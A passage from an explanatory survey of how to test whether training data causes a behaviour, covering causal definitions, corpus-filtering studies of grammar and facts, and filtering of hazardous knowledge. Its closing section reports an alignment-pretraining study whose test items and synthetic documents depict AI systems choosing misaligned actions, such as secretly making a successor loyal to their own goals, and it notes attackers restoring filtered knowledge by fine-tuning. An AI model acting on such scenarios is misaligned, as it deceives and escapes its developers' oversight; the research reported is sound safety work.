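Halpern's modified definition of 2015 changes the second step. One may still hold other variables fixed, but only at their actual values, which makes the third step unnecessary. Billy did throw, so one can't test Suzy's throw by supposing that he didn't, and as long as he throws, the bottle breaks whether or not she does. Switching off both throws does save the bottle, so the cause is the pair, and each throw is only part of a cause.

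When Suzy's stone arrives first, the two definitions agree that her throw is a cause and Billy's is not, provided the model includes variables for which stone hits. Billy's stone hits only if he throws and Suzy's does not hit. Under the modified definition, Suzy's throw is a cause because, with "Billy's stone hits" held at its actual value of 0, nothing would hit the bottle if she did not throw, and it would survive. Billy's throw is not a cause because the bottle would break without it, whichever variables are held at their actual values. Under the original definition, Billy's throw fails at the third step, which requires the bottle to break when Suzy does not throw, Billy does, and "Billy's stone hits" is restored to 0. In that case the bottle stays whole.

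Halpern argues that the modified definition distinguishes cases that the original does not. If a forest burns only when both lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, each event is a cause under both definitions. If either event alone is enough, each is still a cause under the original definition, but only part of a cause under the modified one.

The verdict also depends on the choice of variables. Halpern adds variables to the second forest to record whether the fire came from lightning alone, from the match alone, or from both. With these variables included, the lightning and the match each count as a cause under the modified definition. Halpern regards this as a virtue, since somebody who includes such variables evidently cares about how the fire started. Two teams with the same training runs can therefore reach different verdicts because one of them also recorded what happened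 during training.

Halpern also proves that any but-for cause is a cause under every version of the definition. The definitions therefore agree whenever a clean removal succeeds, and the choice between them matters only when a removal fails. Even then, they may agree. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a version of the NESS test matches the Halpern-Pearl definition, and these conditions hold in all the examples that Halpern and Pearl had discussed.

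No definition of "cause" satisfies everyone. Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *What caused what?*, complain that researchers patch their definitions after each new counterexample, which gives little reason to trust them beyond the examples already tested. Andreas and Günther (2022) argue that the strategy counterfactual theories use to solve overdetermination and preemption fails in other cases, such as when somebody switches a train between two tracks that later rejoin. Developers can avoid choosing a definition by reporting which combinations of factors they trained with and what each produced. Readers can then apply the definition they prefer.

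### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. Let k be the smallest number of other things one must change before the effect depends on the factor in question. The factor's degree of responsibility is then

1 / (k + 1)

and it is 0 if the factor is not a cause at all. With two stones that strike together, one must stop Billy before Suzy's throw matters. So k is 1, and each throw has a degree of 1/2. If ten data sources are each enough to make the assistant flatter, developers must remove nine of them before the tenth makes a difference. Then k is 9 and each source has a degree of 1/10.

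Chockler and Halpern also consider an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. Five voters have to switch before one further vote decides the outcome, so each voter's degree is 1/6. The eleven degrees add up to 11/6, so they are not shares of a whole. Likewise, when forum text and preference training are both needed, each has a degree of 1. Shapley values, which some attribution methods use, do divide credit into shares. The degree is more useful as a measure of how well a behaviour would survive removals. In the simplest case, where the causes are ten duplicates, a degree of 1/10 for each means that the flattery would survive the loss of any nine.

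When Suzy's stone arrives first, her degree of responsibility is 1 if we can hold Billy's miss fixed while supposing she had not thrown. Chockler and Halpern note that this combination might seem unreasonable, since Billy never misses a bottle that is still there. If we rule it out, Suzy's degree is 1/2.

A figure of one tenth can also reflect uncertainty about which cause was responsible. Chockler and Halpern describe a firing squad of ten in which only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The shooter with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Before anyone checks the rifles, each shooter's expected degree of responsibility, which Chockler and Halpern call the degree of blame, is 1/10. Removing one shooter at random would save the prisoner one time in ten, but would never save him if all ten rifles had live bullets. Anyone who reports that a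 data source has "a tenth of the responsibility" should therefore explain whether ten sources were interchangeable or one unidentified source was solely responsible.

### Removing from the full recipe and adding to the bare one

To test two factors, A and B, developers can train four models: one with both factors, one with only A, one with only B, and one with neither. The rest of the recipe stays the same. Each model scores 1 if the behaviour appears and 0 if it does not. The effect of removing A is the score with both factors minus the score with only B. The effect of adding A is the score with only A minus the score with neither.

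| How the behaviour arises | Effect of removing A from the full recipe | Effect of adding A to the empty recipe |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B are both needed | 1 − 0 = 1 (behaviour disappears) | 0 − 0 = 0 (no change) |
| A OR B is enough | 1 − 1 = 0 (no change) | 1 − 0 = 1 (behaviour appears) |
| Only B matters | 1 − 1 = 0 (no change) | 0 − 0 = 0 (no change) |
| Only A matters | 1 − 0 = 1 (behaviour disappears) | 1 − 0 = 1 (behaviour appears) |

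Removal finds factors joined by AND but misses factors joined by OR, and addition does the reverse. Developers who only remove things cannot tell a duplicate from a source that does nothing, because removing either has a measured effect of 0. If developers instead add forum text to a recipe without preference training and the assistant does not flatter, they cannot tell from that result alone whether the forum text does nothing or needs preference training to have an effect.

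In these four cases the two experiments together identify the structure, although they cannot separate overdetermination from preemption, which both belong in the OR row. With a third factor, both experiments can miss a cause. Suppose that the assistant flatters if its training includes both forum text and preference training, or if it includes a set of scripted flattering dialogues. This is Mackie's formula, (A and X) or Y. Removing the forum text from the full recipe changes nothing, because the dialogues are enough. Adding it to the empty recipe also changes nothing, because preference training is missing. Forum text is still an INUS condition of flattery. To detect this, the developers have to remove it from a recipe that includes preference training and lacks the dialogues.

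Trying every combination soon becomes too expensive. Ten data sources allow 1,024 recipes, and training all of them at the price of the largest Olmo 3 model would cost about $2.8 billion. It is much cheaper to remove all ten sources at once. If the flattery survives, the rest of the recipe is enough to produce it. If it disappears, the developers can add the sources back one at a time, for eleven new runs in total. They will find every source that restores the flattery when added alone to the rest of the recipe, but miss those that work only in combination. Testing all the pairs would take another 45 runs.

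### Why successful removals do not form a chain

Researchers who can't test a long causal path from end to end may test its links instead. Even if they show that the first factor was needed for the second and the second for the behaviour, they can't conclude that the first was needed for the behaviour. Another example by Hall, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, shows why. A boulder comes loose above a mountain trail and rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and walks on unharmed. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and would not have walked on without ducking, but would still have walked on if the boulder had never come loose.

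Both statements about the links are true, but against different backgrounds. Ducking was necessary only because a boulder was coming, so the second statement applies when the boulder is falling, while the conclusion is about what happens without it.

The same thing can happen in training. Suppose a company's pretraining data contain a lot of abusive text, and the developers add a politeness stage only because they notice it. The finished assistant is rude in 2 conversations out of 100. If they keep the text but skip the stage, it is rude in 40. A model trained without either the text or the stage is also rude in only 2, so the abusive text did not make the assistant more polite overall. Testing each link separately could still suggest that it did, because the developers would not have added the stage without the text, and the assistant would be ruder without the stage. Researchers who trace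 a circuit one link at a time risk a similar mistake when the first component both creates a problem and triggers the second component, which corrects it.

Philosophers disagree about whether *causation*, as opposed to dependence, carries over from link to link. Lewis held that it does and accepted that the boulder caused the hiker to walk on. He thought this sounds wrong because boulders generally stop hikers, and people confuse what generally happens with what happened here. He also had a theoretical reason to keep the principle, since his solution for the two assassins depends on chains. Philosophers who can explain preemption another way are freer to give it up. Developers who want to know what would happen without the abusive text get the same answer on either view, and they can find it only by testing the whole path.

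Sometimes two causal links don't form a chain because they concern different changes. In an example by Douglas Ehring, Jones throws potassium salts into a fire, which turns the flame purple, and the purple flame ignites something nearby, but the salts do not cause the ignition. Cei Maslen argues that the salts made the flame purple instead of yellow, while the ignition required a flame instead of no flame. Developers could wrongly infer a chain like this with a reward model. Removing forum text might change the style of the answers the reward model prefers, and removing the reward model might end the flattery. The first experiment compares two reward models and the second compares a reward model with none, so together they do not show that forum text made any difference to the flattery.

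## Language models retrained without direct examples of what is tested

Forum text has blurred edges, since anyone who filters it must decide whether a blog comment counts. Grammatical constructions are easier to delimit. A program can search the training text for a particular pattern of words, and researchers can remove the sentences it finds and train a new model on the rest. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, gave the method its name. It usually goes like this:

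1. Write a detector for the construction. This is a search pattern applied to text in which another program has labelled the parts of speech or the grammatical links between words.
2. Remove every sentence that the detector finds.
3. Equalise the amount of text, either by repeating other sentences until the corpus has as many tokens as before, or by trimming all the corpora to the same number of sentences.
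4. Train a new model from the start with the same settings.
5. Test it on the missing construction, typically with pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical. The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

The removed sentences are direct evidence, meaning examples that contain the tested phenomenon. Indirect evidence means examples that lack the phenomenon but help the model learn it.

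### "A beautiful five days"

*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) reports the method's best-known result. It studies phrases such as "a beautiful five days in Texas", which are rare and odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun and a number normally comes before the adjective, as in "five beautiful days". In a corpus of 100 million words, roughly the amount of language a person might encounter while growing up, a detector found 2,448 sentences with the construction, about 0.02% of the total.

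Misra and Mahowald removed these sentences, repeated others to restore the token count, and trained models with 97 million weights, using three random seeds for each version of the corpus. They tested the models on 2,027 phrases that people had rated as clearly acceptable and that did not occur in the training text. Each phrase competed with four faulty versions:

- "a five beautiful days" (wrong order)
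- "beautiful five days" (no article)
- "a five days" (no adjective)
- "a beautiful days" (no number)

The model had to score the correct phrase above all four. With a one-in-two chance of winning each comparison, guessing succeeds (1/2)⁴ = 6.25% of the time. The score was

(1 ÷ length of phrase) × log(probability according to the model ÷ probability according to word frequencies alone)

Dividing by word frequencies matters because removing sentences changes how common each word is. Without this step, a model could score a phrase lower just because its words had become rarer.

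Models trained on the full corpus got about 70% of the phrases right. Models trained without the 2,448 sentences got 47% right, keeping about two thirds of the advantage over guessing. Copying short word sequences cannot explain the remaining accuracy, because a model that only counts sequences of up to four words scored 0% even with the full corpus.

In another version of the corpus, Misra and Mahowald kept the sentences but scrambled the construction into "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this version got 37% right when tested on the scrambled order and 43% on the real one, which the text no longer contained. They had seen many direct examples of the scrambled order, but English has hardly any phrases related to it and many related to the real one.

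The 47% could be misleading if the detector missed some sentences. In a final check by hand, the detector found 17 of 18 genuine cases, which suggests that about 140 remained in the corpus. Misra and Mahowald assumed a worse figure of 300 and simulated the effect of that many missed examples by scrambling only 300 of the 2,448 phrases. If 300 stray examples could teach a construction, these models should have become better at the scrambled order, but their results hardly changed.

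This control is useful but not decisive. A detector that misses one case in five would still have about a 10% chance of missing no more than one of 18 cases, and it would have left about 600 sentences in the training data. The scrambled phrases also have no related constructions elsewhere in English, so a model may learn less from 300 of them than from 300 examples of the real construction.

### What the related constructions add

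To find out where the 47% came from, Misra and Mahowald removed four kinds of sentences that might help a model learn the construction, one kind at a time:

- phrases such as "the beautiful five days" (15,781 cases)
- phrases such as "a few days", in which "a" goes with a plural noun (55,373)
- these phrases together with sentences such as "six months is a long time", in which a plural amount takes a singular verb (62,744)
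- phrases in which an adjective follows "a" or "an", until numbers followed these articles as often as adjectives did (571,874)

As a control, they removed random text equal in amount to the largest of these removals and left all four patterns in place. They then compared the average scores of the correct phrases.

When the direct examples were also missing, three of the four removals lowered the scores substantially, while removing "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference. Removing text at random had much less effect than those three, so the loss of text alone does not explain the drops. When the direct examples were present, the scores stayed closer to those of the model trained on the full corpus, though some removals, such as that of plural amounts treated as singular, still lowered them noticeably.

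In Mackie's terms, the direct examples and the related constructions belong to different sets of conditions, each of which produces above-chance accuracy. The direct examples are replaceable, and the related constructions matter most when those examples are removed. This resembles the OR pattern, in which either factor is enough.

However, the results do not fit an OR perfectly. If they did, removing either kind of evidence alone would not have lowered the scores. But removing the direct examples lowered them by 23 percentage points, and removing some of the related constructions lowered them even when the direct examples remained. The effects are not simply additive either, because a related construction does not raise the scores by the same amount with and without direct examples. "Partly additive" is a better description, since each kind of evidence can partly substitute for the other,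 but having both is better than having either alone.

As with flattery, whether the direct examples were necessary depends on the accuracy threshold. They were unnecessary for accuracy above chance, but necessary in this recipe for accuracy of at least 60%.

Misra and Mahowald removed the related patterns separately, so when one was missing, the model may have learned from another instead. A lower score for the correct phrase also does not prove that the model had become worse at choosing it, because the scores of the faulty versions may have fallen too.

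The effect of removing half the direct examples also depends on which half is removed. Misra and Mahowald split the examples into halves of 1,224 and trained models on each half. Models trained on the half with more varied wording generally gave new phrases higher scores than models trained on the half that kept repeating phrases such as "a great many things".

### Other constructions and other networks

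Patil and colleagues tested whether this kind of learning is common. They wrote 15 filters for a corpus of English Wikipedia articles and trimmed every version to 2.4 million sentences. They trained two types of network on each filtered version and on the unfiltered corpus: transformers, which current language models use, and LSTMs, an older type that processes text one token at a time. They used five random seeds for each combination of corpus and network type, which made 160 models, each with about 67 or 68 million weights.

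On the tests that matched the filter, accuracy fell by an average of 4.62 percentage points for the transformers and 5.41 for the LSTMs. The averages hide some large losses:

| Test pair | Sentences removed | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A sketch of lights doesn't/don't appear" | 18.5% | 82.1% → 74.2% | 81.3% → 58.1% |
| "Only/Even Bill would ever complain" | 0.09% | 92.4% → 63.1% | 98.4% → 91.5% |

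Guessing gives 50%. The LSTMs depended much more on direct evidence than the transformers did in the first test, and the reverse was true in the second. Whether a model needs a data source can thus depend on background conditions such as the type of network. It can also depend on the amount of training, since Sindlinger and colleagues (2026) found that filtering reduces performance more when models are trained on more tokens.

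A small drop in accuracy means different things in different tests. On pairs such as "It's herself who Karen criticized" and "It's herself who criticized Karen", transformers trained on the full corpus scored only 39.2%. They had not learned the rule, so removing examples could not show whether indirect evidence is enough to learn it. Some filters removed a construction only when it contained the words used in the test. The passive filter, for example, removed only passive sentences with the tested verbs. Success on that test shows that a model can extend a familiar construction to new verbs, which is a weaker result than learning the construction without any examples.

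The same two cautions apply to *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026). The poverty of the stimulus argument, which goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, is that children hear too few informative sentences to work out certain rules of grammar, so they must be born with a bias towards the right ones. For example, to turn "The boy who is in the corner is smiling" into a question, you move the second "is" to the front. A child who hears only simple questions might conclude that the first "is" always moves.

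Yang and colleagues built corpora of 10, 30 and 50 million words, mostly transcribed speech, to approximate what a child hears by age five. They removed questions that could reveal the right rule, such as "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?", but kept simple ones such as "Is the boy smiling?". They also removed sentences that could show which noun a word such as "herself" may refer to, which linguists call binding. For comparison, they put both kinds back at their natural rates of about 0.2% and 0.07%.

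At 50 million words, transformers trained without direct evidence got 65.1% of the binding pairs right, and those trained with it got 62.1%. For questions, the figures were 53.8% without direct evidence and 54.1% with it. Chance is 50% for both. The binding result is evidence that a model can partly learn the rule from indirect evidence. The question result is weak evidence about necessity, because the models barely learned the rule either way, but it shows that direct examples at their natural rate were not enough for this type of model at this scale.

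Some properties of a construction may be harder to learn than others. In *Unpacking Let Alone*, Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) studied sentences such as "I couldn't afford the red sunglasses, let alone the black sunglasses". They used the same 100-million-word corpus as Misra and Mahowald. "Let alone" occurs fewer than 300 times in this corpus, and they trained two models on each version of it.

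Three of their tests concern form. Each makes a change that is wrong with "let alone" but acceptable with "and", such as dropping the "not" from "I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone the red crate". The model passes if the change lowers its score at least as much for "let alone" as for "and", whichever colour comes first. The fourth test concerns meaning. After the sentence about sunglasses, the model should assign a higher probability to the black pair costing more. Chance is 25% on all four tests.

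| Sentences removed | Missing "not" | Two full clauses joined | "It is … that" | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 88.1% | 96.5% | 4.9% |
| "Let alone" and three similar phrases (2,312) | 91.9% | 97.6% | 93.7% | 9.3% |
| These and simple comparisons (about 70,000) | 84.9% | 92.1% | 88.9% | 11.2% |
| All with "let" (about 165,000) | 71.8% | 0.0% | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| All with "alone" (about 16,000) | 85.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 3.8% |
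| All with either word (about 180,000) | 62.9% | 0.0% | 7.7% | 6.4% |

The second row suggests that models did not need direct examples to learn the form, but a control test makes this less certain. The test used a change that is acceptable with both "let alone" and "and", so models should have scored near 25%. Instead, the score rose from 37.5% to 58.1% when "let alone" and the similar phrases were removed from the training data. The filtered models gave low scores to "let alone" even in some correct sentences, and this general tendency may explain part of their success on the form tests.

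The small models did not learn the meaning even from the full corpus, so removing data from that corpus cannot show what they would need in order to learn it. GPT-4.1, a much larger model from OpenAI, scored 94% on a version of the same test, so the task is solvable.

### When the filter leaks

A filter that misses direct examples makes them look less necessary than they are. The missed examples may matter even if they are a tiny share of the corpus, since 0.02% of the sentences made a difference of 23 points in the experiment with "a beautiful five days".

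Yang and colleagues checked for leaks by hand. They drew 1,000 sentences that might have revealed the question rule from one filtered corpus and found none that did. Among 1,000 sentences with words such as "herself", they found six that revealed the binding rule, for example "People like her don't often get themselves murdered". This implies about 30 such sentences in a corpus of 1.5 million, which they consider negligible. It is more relevant to compare those 30 with the direct evidence the filter removed, which would be about 1,000 sentences at the natural rate of 0.07%. Roughly 3% may therefore have escaped, or more if many of the removed sentences were false alarms. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reused the filters that Patil and colleagues wrote, and say in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* that the extent of leakage is unknown. They found that removing the 60,000 most influential remaining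 sentences lowered scores by a median of about 12 points more than removing matched random ones.

Facts are harder to filter than constructions, because a text can spread a fact over several sentences. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They further trained an English model of 572 million parameters on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, mixing in some English to keep it from losing what it had learned. To test whether the model could answer in Persian when it had learned a fact only in English, they removed 500 facts from the Persian text, such as Albert Einstein's place of death, and had the models choose the right answer from five plausible ones.

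| Persian training text | Tokens removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | none | 46.6% |
| Without random sentences that mention none of the facts' subjects or objects | 7.79% | 47.2% |
| Without sentences that name both the subject and the object | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| With neutral sentences in place of those that name the subject | 8.09% | 28.0% |

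Oji and colleagues use 26.0% as the baseline because the original English model, which had not trained on Persian, got that score. Guessing gives 20%. Accuracy on the English version of the test stayed between about 52% and 54% in all five cases.

The narrow filter in the third row leaves no Persian sentence that mentions both Einstein and Princeton, but a text can still name Einstein in one sentence and say in the next that he died in Princeton. If Oji and colleagues had stopped there, they might have credited most of the 40.0% to knowledge carried over from English. The models' answers to questions they had got wrong in English support the explanation that they learned facts from such passages. After the narrow filter, they got 30.1% of these questions right in Persian, although they could hardly have carried the answers over from English. After the removal of every sentence that named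 the subject, the figure was 24.4%, almost the same as for the model without Persian training.

The stricter filter left the models only 6.4 points above the baseline, compared with 20.6 for the complete Persian text. English knowledge was therefore a weak substitute for direct evidence in Persian, though some did carry over. With the stricter filter, the models got 39.9% right in Persian when they knew the answer in English and 24.4% when they did not. Facts whose subjects were common in the English text carried over better than facts about subjects such as Persian historical figures. The contrast with grammar is plausible, because a model can learn the pattern in "a beautiful five days" from many similar phrases but can't learn where Einstein died from similar facts.

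### When the filter removes more than its label says

A filter that is too broad can instead make direct examples look more necessary than they are. In the "let alone" experiment, removing every sentence with "let" reduced two of the three form scores to almost zero. Scivetti and colleagues infer that what models know about the separate words "let" and "alone" is central to learning the construction. But a model that has never trained on the word "let" has no usable information about it in any sentence. Scores far below the 25% expected from guessing also suggest a systematic distortion rather than mere ignorance of the rule. The result shows that the model needs some experience of the words, but not that sentences such as "let me see" contain clues to the grammar of "let alone".

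One way to separate these possibilities is to put the missing word back in sentences that carry no relevant information, as Oji and colleagues did with Persian names. Their strict filter had removed Einstein's name along with the facts about him, so the models might have failed only because they could not connect the Persian spelling with what they knew in English. If so, replacing the removed sentences with neutral ones that contained the name should have helped, but accuracy fell further, from 32.4% to 28.0%. This is evidence against the missing name as the main problem, but it is not conclusive, because the replacement sentences may have done harm themselves. Oji and colleagues suggest that these sentences taught the model a shallow association with the name, or that their repetition made the model worse.

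Even a narrow filter can affect behaviour that it does not target. Yang and colleagues also tested "wanna", which can replace "want to" in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?". Their filters did not target this rule, yet among transformers trained on 50 million words, the filtered models scored 84.9% and the unfiltered ones 75.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that removing other questions made questions with "wanna" relatively more common, but the filters removed only about 0.3% of sentences, so any such shift must have been small. Among LSTMs at the same scale, the filtered models scored lower, at 63.6% compared with 71.7%. With three seeds per condition and standard deviations across seeds of up to 17 points, some of these differences may be due to chance.

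## Models retrained without hazardous knowledge or without text about AI

Some scientific text could help a person build a weapon, and many developers would like their models to know less of it. Several teams have therefore retrained models on data that omits a whole subject, whereas Oji and colleagues removed only single facts. These teams expect attackers to try to restore the missing knowledge, so some also measure how hard it is to restore.

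### A subject filtered out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They filtered the training data to remove a part of biology that researchers use as a harmless stand-in for knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons.

The filter searched every document for terms typical of papers on the subject. The stricter version dropped each document with at least two such terms, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a final phase of higher-quality text. In the milder version, a classifier (a small network trained to sort text) rechecked the flagged documents from the final phase, and about half were kept. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice to reach 550 billion tokens.

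The usual test of this knowledge has four options per question, so guessing gives 25%. But O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gives 46%, so a model can do well without knowing any biology. They therefore made two harder versions. The first leaves out questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. The second never shows the model the options together, and instead measures the probability it assigns to each answer separately. The filtered models scored below the unfiltered model but above chance on the first version, and no better than chance on the second. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense hardly changed.

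EleutherAI, the research group that trained the models, bases the causal claim in *Deep Ignorance*, its summary for general readers, on the experiment's design, in which models with the same size and settings differed only in their data. This is Mill's method of difference, and it supports the conclusion that the flagged documents, taken together, made a difference in this training recipe.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried supplying the missing information in the prompt. They had a language model write 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt. The filter had withheld facts the models needed to answer from memory, but they could still read a passage about biology and draw conclusions from it.

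Fine-tuning on the kind of text the filter had removed also restored some of the knowledge. After 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, the filtered models had improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. EleutherAI does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited amounts of good data.

Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores. The same treatment quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal signals when the unwanted subject comes up. Unrelated text cannot teach a model the missing biology, so any knowledge that returns must still have been in the weights. The comparison therefore separates models that never learned the subject from models that learned it and had it suppressed.

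### A small drop and a filter that failed

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers' filter targeted harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained models in pairs, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples.

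On a four-option test, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a reduction of 33%, because they count only the part of the score above chance:

(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model thus kept two thirds of a small advantage over guessing. The remaining advantage may come from documents the filter missed, from ordinary knowledge of chemistry and biology, or from test-taking tricks such as choosing the longest answer. The two scores are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

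Chen and colleagues tested several classifiers on synthetic documents, and a large language model with written instructions did best. When they combined it with their usual classifier to make a second filter for the real pretraining data, the trained model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than the model trained without filtering. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. The classifier's good score on synthetic documents was not enough to show that it removed the right text. A team that had tried only this filter might have concluded that hazardous text makes no difference to hazardous knowledge.

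### What a 7,000-fold slowdown measures

Filters usually keep or drop whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. They chose medicine as a harmless subject to remove and biology as a neighbouring one to keep, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. In one variant, called loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but never trains on predicting them. In the other, called removal, a placeholder also replaces those tokens in the input.

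Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token. A document filter therefore removes a lot of non-medical text and still lets many medical passages through.

After token filtering, the largest models scored near chance on two medical exams, slightly worse than before on biology, and about the same on other subjects. Their answers to general requests were hardly worse, but their answers to medical questions were much less coherent and accurate, and some answers repeated the same words over and over. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning, one model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

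The most striking figure in the study is a compute slowdown. It starts from the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text

The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the equivalent figure was about 1/30.

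The larger figure seems to be an extrapolation. With the training schedule that Rathi and Radford used, compute grows roughly with the square of model size, so their smallest and largest models differ in compute by a factor of about 900. An unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the largest model's compute would be smaller than their smallest model, so its loss has to be estimated by extending a fitted line.

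Even if a slowdown is taken at face value, it does not show that medical text is necessary for predicting medical text well. Suppose that the loss of unfiltered models halves with every 10-fold increase in compute, and the loss of filtered models with every 100-fold increase. If both start from the same loss at the same compute, the filtered model needs 10 times as much compute as the unfiltered one to halve its loss, 100 times as much to quarter it and 1,000 times as much to cut it to an eighth. The slowdown grows without limit, yet the filtered model can reach all of these losses. The real curves resemble this example in that loss on medical text fell with compute in both series, but more slowly in the filtered one.

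The slowdown therefore measures how much extra compute a model needs to learn about medicine from neighbouring subjects, everyday language and whatever the filter missed. To show that a model can't reach the target this way, researchers would need a curve that levels off above the target however much compute they add. They can more modestly claim that, within a given compute budget and with no medical text in later training or in the prompt, a model may well need medical text in pretraining to reach a certain score. This claim of necessity applies only to a range of training recipes, defined partly by the compute budget.

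The slowdown also depends heavily on the filter. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training cut the slowdown by about a factor of ten. The difference between the 30-fold and 7,000-fold slowdowns therefore partly reflects how much medical text got through.

An attacker who has medical papers can fine-tune on them instead of using a slower method. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models on such papers until they matched the unfiltered model, and compared the number of tokens this took with the number needed after unlearning, which is meant to erase knowledge from a finished model. At the largest size, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the unlearned model, the one trained with loss masking 3 times as many, and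 the one trained with document filtering only 1.5 times as many. All of them recovered. For a safety team, it may be enough that recovery takes more training than most attackers can manage, but this is a different finding from the loss of a capability, and a team should not report one as the other.

### Confining a subject to weights that can be deleted

Filters err in both directions. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, put the precision of the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* at 44% when it catches 98% of the targeted documents, so more than half of what it flags does not belong to the subject. They developed a method that tolerates labelling errors better. It reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, in one experiment a single attention head out of 32 and 64 out of 4,096 other units in each layer. Training then follows three rules:

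- Text labelled as belonging to the subject adjusts only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the network with the reserved weights switched off.
- Text without a clear label trains the whole network in the normal way.

After training, the researchers permanently set the reserved weights to zero. The method, which they call selective gradient masking, combines retraining with a knockout, except that the network's training is designed to account for the later deletion.

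Mislabelled text does less harm under these rules because, once the reserved weights handle most of the subject, mislabelled passages about it tend to adjust mainly those weights too. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a model of 64 million weights trained on simple stories in English and Spanish, from which they wanted to remove Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, without a label. With a filter, all of these tokens would have had their full effect on the model. After the deletion, the model instead predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

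In a more realistic test, they used gradient masking to remove biology from a model of 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. They compared it with two models trained on filtered data, one without biology articles and the other also without articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given loss on other subjects, the model with gradient masking predicted biology worse than both. This suggests that part of the filtered models' remaining ability to predict biology came from direct evidence, in biology passages that the filters had missed inside other articles.

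But deleting weights can also damage a network in ways unrelated to missing knowledge. Shilov and colleagues therefore measured how long each model took to relearn biology. The models with gradient masking and with the stricter filter both needed 350 fine-tuning steps to match the unfiltered model. The model with the looser filter needed 325, and an unlearned model needed only 50. These figures support the claim that the knowledge was absent and not just suppressed, but they give little reason to think that gradient masking removed more of it than strict filtering did. Gradient masking also used about 5% more compute. Models this small cannot answer exam questions on hazardous subjects, so all the evidence comes from measurements of loss.

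### Removing and adding text about AI

Filtering training data can remove the facts that a capability depends on. What to remove to change a disposition is less obvious, because a model can take an action that its training data never described. One candidate is text about AI. Web pages contain many stories and essays about machines that deceive people or seize power, and a model asked to act as an AI assistant might treat them as a description of its role.

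Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this idea on models of 6.9 billion weights, trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, generated 4,174 test questions from essays, podcast transcripts and a textbook on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one aligned (in keeping with what developers and users want) and one misaligned, so guessing would score 50%. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the system's own goals. Each model answered every question in four wordings and with the options in both orders.

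Tice and colleagues compared an unfiltered model with three others. For the filtered model, they used a list of terms to flag 9.30% of the pretraining documents and 7.88% of the midtraining documents, and replaced these with randomly chosen documents from the rest. They trained the other two models on all the original text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the training tokens. In these documents, AI systems face situations like those in the test and choose the misaligned action (for one model) or the aligned one (for the other), with reasons for the choice. The synthetic documents covered the 2,671 test questions based on articles but not the 1,503 based on a textbook, so that the researchers could see whether any effect carried over to questions the documents didn't cover.

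All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Some further models received the synthetic text only in midtraining, or only in a short extra phase after it. The table gives the share of misaligned choices:

| Text about AI | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
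| Filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% |
| Misalignment text added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% |
| Misalignment text added in midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 44.6% |
| Misalignment text added after midtraining only | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% |
| Alignment text added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% |

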